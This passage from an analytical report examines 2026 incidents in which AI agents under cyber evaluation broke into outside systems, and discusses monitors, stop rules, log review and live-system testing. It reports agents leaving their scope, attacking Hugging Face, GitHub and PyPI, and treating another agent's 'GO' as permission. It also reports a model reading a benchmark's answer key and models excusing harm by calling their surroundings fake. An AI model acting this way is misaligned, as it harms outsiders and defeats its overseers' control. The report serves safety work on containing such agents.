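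OpenAI similarly says that its current monitor of written reasoning would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI does not give the exact time, so the alert could still have come after the agents took over the application hosted on Modal on 9 July. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claim, because OpenAI's plans for preventing another attack were outside their review.

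The claim is plausible, but an earlier alarm might not have led to an earlier stop. OpenAI's staff had already received an alarm on 27 June.

Anthropic said that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the incidents. Casar objected that outsiders can test such claims only if they have the records. Other researchers can now try their own monitors on the published Mythos 5 record, but not on the records of the other three incidents.

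### The cost of false alarms

Serious violations are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose agents leave their scope in 10 of 100,000 runs, and a monitor catches nine of these but wrongly flags 1% of the other runs. Staff would receive about 1,009 alarms, of which only nine would be genuine. Checking them all at half an hour each would take more than 500 hours.

People who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so models trained in those environments for longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

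One option is to end every flagged run automatically, so that a false alarm does little harm. With the monitor in the example, the tester would lose about 1% of the runs and could repeat them. Staff could then check the alarms without time pressure. This would be much harder to justify for a monitor like Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which would end nearly every run.

Automatic stops can also distort the results. A monitor may be most likely to flag the runs in which an agent is persistent or inventive, and ending those runs would make the model look less capable than it is. The tester should report stopped runs separately rather than count them as failures.

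### Who can stop a run, and how quickly

Under OpenAI's new rules, the company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, it pages staff at any hour, and they can end the experiment. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The most important change is that staff must show that an alarm is false before they can let a run continue. On 27 June the alarm was real, but staff could let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI describes the new rule in connection with its monitors of written reasoning, but the rule should also cover network security tools, such as the one that raised the June alarm.

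Together, the two limits allow up to an hour between detection and a pause. A pause within an hour would have been soon enough to protect the stored passwords on 19 July, when the agents read them two hours and 40 minutes after the alarm. It might have been too late on 11 July, when an agent uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face at 4.35 UTC and some of the company's production passwords were on the message board for other agents to use by 5.04.

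When a stopping condition arises, such as accidental damage or contact with user data, human penetration testers pause before discussing it. OpenAI instead lets the activity continue while staff investigate, even though its agents work much faster than people and more than a thousand may be running at once.

A developer could follow the same order as human testers by pausing a run as soon as a severe alert appears, then using the half-hour to decide whether to resume. Some tasks would fail because connections timed out, but the tester could rerun them. Anthropic's new monitor goes further and ends the task before a person reviews it.

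A rule that relies on staff also has to cover what happens if nobody answers. OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if paged staff do not respond within a short time. Until that exists, a missed page could leave the agents running. A simple safeguard would be to end every run automatically unless a supervisor regularly renews permission.

In a consented test of a live system, the owner's contact should also be able to stop the agent directly, without first convincing the developer that something is wrong. The student who supervised ARTEMIS could do this. The agent also needs a working way to stop, which the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did not have.

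### Stopping every agent and restarting safely

Ending one run may achieve little when agents share passwords and plans. AISI also cut off access to its most capable models the same day. OpenAI took longer, reporting that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family by 23 July, but six days later it found another version still in use. It is developing a tool to halt every run of a given type, agent or task at once.

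Agents can also leave things behind after a run ends. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and they disabled 311 parts of the package service that agents had used for messages. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agent had left there. A plan for stopping a test should therefore include a search for accounts, programs and stolen passwords.

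A restart needs the same care. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July without understanding how the agents were cooperating. Its new procedure is supposed to clarify who may approve a restart, as the plan for a penetration test by humans does. Whoever approves the restart should ask why the agents left their scope as well as how they got out.

### Searching the records afterwards

Live monitors will miss some intrusions, so testers also need to review completed runs. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but generally checked only a sample of records afterwards. A sample can easily miss rare events. A random 1% of the 141,006 runs in the company's July search would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six in which Claude attacked outsiders.

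The July search missed the January incident because of an error in selecting which records to examine. Reading the selected records more carefully would not have uncovered it. A complete list of test environments, with the network logs for each, would make such gaps easier to find.

Anthropic's later search was much broader, covering about 481 million records. The first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2%. Reviewing those at one minute each would take a person more than 17 years without a break, so Claude reviewed them instead. It found the Mythos 5 incident, which the offline monitor would have missed. But no person or model examined the other 98% after the first scan, so an intrusion that left none of the expected traces could have gone unnoticed.

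AISI had only 122 runs to check, so it could combine automated scanning with manual analysis by experts. It is also auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. OpenAI reviewed billions of runs and found the Medicare intrusion nearly eight weeks after it happened.

A late review still allows the tester to tell victims what happened, but a prompt one can also prevent the next intrusion. If Anthropic had checked the January run when it finished, it could have learned of the open connection about three months before the next known incident.

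## Whether labs should test offensive capabilities on live systems

A review of the records comes too late to protect the owner of a system that an agent has already entered. The surest protection is to keep agents away from live systems, but some testers argue that tests without outside contact give misleading results. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that AI developers and security companies were debating in August 2026 whether to connect their sandboxes to the internet. TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) points out that this would reverse a generation of practice.

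### Three proposals

Testers could give an agent open internet access but simulate its target, as AISI did in July. They could let it attack a live system whose owner has consented, as in the ARTEMIS study. Or they could let it attack live systems whose owners have not consented.

In the August debate about internet access, Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, and others suggested that certain models may need controlled access to realistic online environments. Federico Charosky, founder of the Scottish security firm Quorum Cyber, sounded more resigned. "We can't put this genie back in the box," he told Insurance Journal, because people are already testing models on the internet, intentionally or not. He did not argue for attacking strangers, and none of the developers, institutes and practitioners discussed below defends tests without consent.

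Anyone who argues for testing live systems without the owner's consent would have to show that such tests measure something a consented test cannot. An owner can agree to a test and hide it from the staff who defend the system, as banks do under DORA, so a surprise test does not require going without consent. A better argument is that organisations that agree to an attack are probably better defended than those that refuse, so their results may understate what an agent could do to an average company. But testers could reduce this bias by paying smaller and weaker organisations to take part. Getting consent would also avoid a serious legal problem, since a tester who chose to enter a system without permission would have the intent that was missing from the 2026 intrusions.

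The case for more realistic testing, pieced together from what its defenders say, has four premises: safeguards depend on knowing what a model can do, tests on simulated ranges measure this badly, tests under live conditions measure it better, and testers can keep the added risk acceptable.

### Do safeguards depend on knowing true capability?

Developers say they match their safeguards to a model's capabilities. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how several companies identify the ways an attacker might use a model, assess the relevant capabilities, and add safeguards where necessary. AISI calls evaluations a key tool for deciding whether the measures against a risk are sufficient.

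*Path to Astra* (2026) explains that further evaluations convinced OpenAI that its Astra model met the company's "Critical" threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It therefore needed stronger safeguards during development and before release.

However, OpenAI took precautions before it had this result. In August, with only preliminary evidence about Astra, it paused any internal work with the model that did not meet its new security requirements. If a developer can take precautions before it knows whether a model has a capability, it has less need for a risky test to find out.

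However, precautions require computing power and can hinder defenders. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. During the July attack, commercial models refused when Hugging Face staff asked them to analyse the attacker's commands, according to Forrester, a research and advisory company. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves, and analysed more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. A developer that knows more about its model's abilities may be able to avoid blocking defenders.

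A developer needs only enough evidence to choose between levels of protection. Suppose strict safeguards on a harmless model cause a loss of 1 unit, and loose safeguards on a dangerous model cause a loss of 20. Strict safeguards are then the better choice whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1 in 21, or about 5%.

If a simulated test leaves a 60% chance that a model is dangerous, the developer should already choose strict safeguards, and a live test could change that decision only if the model's attack failed. If a dangerous model would succeed in 80% of live attempts and a harmless one in none, one failed attack would lower the chance of danger to 23%, two to about 6%, and three to about 1%. The developer would therefore need three failed attacks to justify looser safeguards.

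Based on these invented numbers, live tests seem least useful for models that already look dangerous in simulation and more useful for models that did badly there, because a single success on a live system would reveal a danger that the simulation had missed.

### What simulated tests get wrong

Simulated tests can err in either direction, depending on what they leave out:

| Feature of the test | Likely effect on the result | Example |
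|---|---|---|
| No defenders | Overstates ability | AISI's Zero Energy range |
| An accidental shortcut | Overstates ability | The configuration error in Zero Energy |
| A clearly marked goal | Overstates ability, because the agent need not work out what is valuable | Capture-the-flag exercises |
| No internet access | Understates ability | Most of Anthropic's cyber evaluations |
| Agents kept apart | Understates what a group can do | ExploitGym as OpenAI intended to run it |

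Evaluators accept some of these limits. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* recommends capture-the-flag tests for narrow skills, such as discovering a flaw and developing an exploit. Evan Peña, a co-founder of the security start-up Armadin, told Axios (*AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, 2026) that his team had to stop its agent from constantly looking for flags, because in a real environment "you're going to find a database". An agent that does well on capture-the-flag tests may waste time on a company's network looking for flags that aren't there.

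The lack of defenders could be the most important difference between a test range and a live system. If an attack takes 20 steps and a defender has a 5% chance of catching the agent at each one, an agent that always succeeds on an undefended range would succeed in about 36% of attempts. If the chance is 20% per step, it would succeed in about 1%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy are compatible with either figure. An agent might also act more stealthily if there were signs of monitoring, but an undefended range gives it no reason to.

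Comparisons between simulated and real performance are rare. In the ARTEMIS study, good laboratory results did not guarantee success on the live network. The July attack is evidence that simulated tests can also underestimate what agents can do. GPT-5.6 Sol never reached the goal of Zero Energy, yet one of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server. Agents running on a different model had found much of the route, so Sol might not have managed this alone. But a real attacker can also combine models, and testing one agent at a time on a range would miss that danger. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* warns that agents that share discoveries can combine weaknesses into a route that is not apparent from assessing each weakness separately.

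Closed tests can still reveal a great deal. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitBench, an internal benchmark of 20 severe vulnerabilities, and the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI learned that Astra could discover new flaws without testing it on a third party's server. Success in simulation can therefore be good evidence of a dangerous skill, though failure is weak evidence that the model is safe. Testers can also close some of the gaps without a live target by adding human defenders to a range or letting a group of agents work together.

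A harder problem is that a model may recognise the test. This matters more for predicting whether an agent would attack a real organisation than for measuring whether it can carry out an attack. In Anthropic's later exercises on a simulated internet, every model that caused severe harm had correctly said that at least some of its surroundings were fake. The same model might have been more careful with real people, or it might still have excused its actions by saying that its surroundings were fake, as Mythos 5 did on PyPI.

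More realistic simulations may not solve this. Anthropic notes that cyber ranges commonly contain realistic details, so such details alone are not clear evidence to a model that it has left the exercise. As ranges become more realistic, models have more reason to mistake real systems for simulated ones. Testers who use realistic ranges therefore need a reliable way to tell the agent where the exercise ends, and barriers that contain the agent if it tries to go past that limit.

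### Do live conditions measure it better?

Irregular has made the most direct argument for allowing internet access in tests. Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it is less realistic. Lahav says a benchmark has to get as close as possible to the actual threat scenario. The argument is plausible for attacks that depend on current information, such as a company's recent hiring notices or a newly leaked password.

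But internet access can also spoil a measurement. Frontier Security, a US testing firm, evaluated the open-weight model Kimi with AISI's benchmark software. ComplexDiscovery reports that the model went to GitHub, copied the benchmark's files and read the answers. Axios counted Kimi among the models that had broken out of containment, but Frontier clarified that the sandbox had not given it unrestricted internet access. The firm had approved a list of sites for maintaining software packages, and GitHub was reachable through it. The result usefully showed that Kimi could find an answer key, but it is little evidence of how well Kimi can hack.

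Testers can keep their answers offline, so this objection applies to careless tests more than to internet access in general. A poor target is harder to fix. The website that several models attacked by mistake from Irregular's environment lacked common security practices, and Irregular says most leading models could easily exploit it. The company therefore believes the incident reveals nothing particularly notable about any model's capabilities. The site's owner suffered a real intrusion, and the testers learned less than they would have from a well-built test range.

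Contact with real systems also did not stop Mythos 5 and Anthropic's research model from thinking they were in a test. Their prompts had wrongly told them they were offline, so a test with honest instructions might go better. But the model would then know its operators were watching a real attack, and might behave more cautiously than it would for a criminal.

Testing on live systems is most useful for capturing conditions that a tester cannot easily invent, such as old software that nobody remembered to switch off or staff who are busy with other work. An owner who consents to the test can provide these conditions. Giving the agent internet access during a simulated test does not, because the target is still a simulated network and the agent mostly gains information and tools. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports a case for testing models in environments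 that resemble production systems, to see how quickly they can bypass security controls or move through a network. That is a reason to build better test ranges or find consenting partners, neither of which requires access to systems whose owners have not consented.

### Can testers keep the added risk acceptable?

The best evidence that labs can safely test offensive capabilities on live systems comes from the ARTEMIS study, in which a person watched every session and no agent left the authorised scope. Many security practitioners also consider breakouts a familiar problem. Snehal Antani, chief executive of the security company Horizon3.ai, told Axios that his team saw similar breakouts in 2019 and accused AI developers of "fear-mongering". He and Peña recommend treating agents like employees who might turn against the company, by limiting their permissions and logging everything they do.

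Antani's example is less reassuring than he suggests. His co-founder was running a prototype on his home network when the agent found the control page of a sound card, looked up the default password online and logged in. A misconfigured firewall then let it go beyond the home network and scan other systems. Experienced people had built the agent, and it was far less capable than the agents of 2026, but an ordinary mistake still exposed outsiders to it.

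Outsiders bear this risk but have no say in the decision. A developer learns something about its model, and the public may benefit from better safeguards, but a failure harms whoever the agent happens to find. Hugging Face staff had to work through thousands of attack events, and the maintainers of myNetwork had to deal with fake identities meant to deceive them. An insurer or a developer could compensate victims afterwards, but only if someone reported what had happened. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a research scientist at the security company SentinelOne, warned in Insurance Journal that there may be victims nobody knows about.

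Attacks on shared services such as GitHub and PyPI spread the harm further, because these services distribute software to people who have no connection with the test, and neither can ask all of them for permission. According to AISI, GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. AISI and GitHub also had to notify the users the agent had contacted. Even an unsuccessful attack may make maintainers more suspicious of honest newcomers who offer help.

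Enforcing the scope is difficult because a capable agent can find a reason to ignore it. OpenAI recounts that during the July attack, an agent planning to run code on Hugging Face's systems recognised that its task did not include harming them, and paused. Another agent, which had no right to give permission, then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. Although the first agent had understood that it needed permission, it treated this message as authorisation and continued. Other agents on the same board refused to take part, so the outcome depended on which agent faced the decision.

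Monitors can reduce the risk without removing it. If a monitor had stopped 90% of the runs in which AISI's agents overstepped, one of the 122 runs would still have harmed or endangered an outsider.

The fourth premise therefore holds for only some proposals. When the target's owner consents, a firewall can limit the agent to the listed addresses, a supervisor can end the session, and the owner has accepted much of the remaining risk. Open internet access removes that limit on who might be harmed. Testers may be able to justify access to a few sites for downloading tools, but the 2026 results make it very hard to justify open access for a highly capable model with its cyber classifiers off.

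Tests without consent cannot meet the premise, because they involve deliberately breaking into an outsider's system, and better precautions would not remove that intrusion. In the other two proposals, harm to an outsider is an accident that testers try to prevent.

### Where developers, testers and critics stand

Anthropic has not ruled out internet access in principle. In July it called for a broader conversation about how to test agents safely and realistically, including how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks. Its partners now work without internet access by default. The company's later view that its models were partly at fault makes testing with internet access harder to defend, because better configuration alone would not remove the danger.

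AISI still wants realistic tests, but its staff must now justify internet access. It says its earlier settings were common practice in the field. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes critics who thought AISI obviously should not have given the models open access so soon after the Hugging Face attack, though Schneier himself was more favourable. The article also notes that AISI, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, published some of the prompts from its evaluation, which makes it easier for outsiders to judge whether the instructions were at fault.

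OpenAI takes the strictest position on its own work, banning direct and indirect internet access for high-risk workloads, but it has been more flexible with outside testers. In August, it promised to review how it assesses their requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, along with the scope, monitoring and stopping conditions of their tests. It did not say it would refuse such requests. If partners could run tests that OpenAI forbids its own staff to run, the danger would move to organisations with less money to contain it.

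Irregular, an independent evaluator, is preparing a white paper on standards for internet access. TNW notes that the company has a stake in the question because its own misconfigurations let models onto the internet. Irregular also sells realistic tests. Neither point refutes its argument that internet access improves measurement, but both are reasons to want evidence from someone else. No developer or institute has published a comparison of the same model's results on the same cyber range with and without internet access.

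Forrester would allow high-capability evaluations, but it wants testers to govern them as offensive operations, with explicit authorisation, conditions for aborting, a named person in charge of incidents, and a procedure for notifying outsiders. It also criticises benchmarks that reward an agent for finishing a task and do not penalise it for crossing a boundary. This criticism is sensible, because a test that scores only whether the agent captured the flag gives the same score to an agent that stayed in scope and one that broke into a stranger's server to get it.

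According to The National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes*, other researchers doubt that the main problem is technical. They believe that people largely understand how to secure a test environment, but that cost and competition discourage developers from doing it. Some want oversight of testing inside the laboratories. A voluntary programme that the United States is considering would let the government assess a model 30 days before its release, which would be too late to prevent an incident earlier in development.

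The affected organisations have the strongest reason to object to open testing, but they have said the least in the argument about it. After the attack, Hugging Face's chief executive made requests that were more about openness and better defences than about how to test, and most of the other victims are anonymous.

### Alternatives to live targets

A replica of a real network would preserve much of the detail that makes live systems useful for testing. The tester could copy an organisation's software and settings, replace the personal data with invented records, and hire people to defend the network. The agent could then destroy anything without harming the organisation's customers. But the copy would lack whatever its builders did not know about, such as a forgotten server or an unofficial connection to a supplier, so the test could not measure how well an agent exploits what an organisation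 does not know about its own systems. The hired defenders would also expect an attack.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce sensitive real systems and, after the recent failures of containment, should not try to. Testers should state the limits of a result instead of presenting the score as a complete measure of risk. For a replica, that could mean reporting which services, users and defenders it left out.

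A cached copy of the internet would let an agent read documentation and find known tools, which makes it a good substitute for measuring how much public information helps the agent. It would not measure anything that requires a response from the outside world, such as opening an account, testing a leaked password or deceiving a stranger into running a program. Testers could fill some of these gaps with imitation services and simulated people, although Mythos 5 dismissed the people it met in such an exercise as bots or actors. The agent might also notice missing pages and infer that it was in a test.

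The closest substitute for a real attack is a test on a consenting partner's system in which a person must approve each step before the agent takes it. The reviewer can refuse an action before it does harm. The test also produces a record of the proposed steps that the reviewer refused, which is direct evidence of how well the agent understands its scope.

A test in which reviewers must approve some of the agent's actions would fail to measure speed and independence. Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its simulated target before it turned to a real one. If a tenth of those had needed approval and each decision had taken two minutes, the reviews would have added six hours. A group of 700 agents working at that rate would need 4,200 hours of review, so this method cannot test an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Every refusal also steers the agent away from a mistake, so the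 score partly reflects the reviewer's judgement. After a hundred harmless requests, a tired reviewer may approve the next one without reading it properly.

Testers could recover some of this by approving routine actions in advance and requiring individual approval only for attempts to log in, run code or change data. The agent would work faster, but the partner would have to accept that a routine action might do unexpected damage. A replica with human defenders would be the better test of speed and teamwork.

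Postponing a test gives the tester time to improve the environment. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. OpenAI paused many workloads until it could move them to more secure environments, and prioritised those for safety and alignment research to minimise delays to useful safety work. But during a postponement nobody learns what the model can do, and defenders get less warning of abilities that competitors or criminals may soon have.

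Postponing a test protects the public only if the developer also postpones the release. Otherwise, the model's customers and the people they attack will discover its abilities first. The developer also has to restrict the model's use inside the company, because an untested agent can do harm there, as the Medicare intrusion showed. Under OpenAI's pause, each workload can resume only after it meets the new security requirements. Without such a condition, commercial pressure could end a postponement before the test is any safer.
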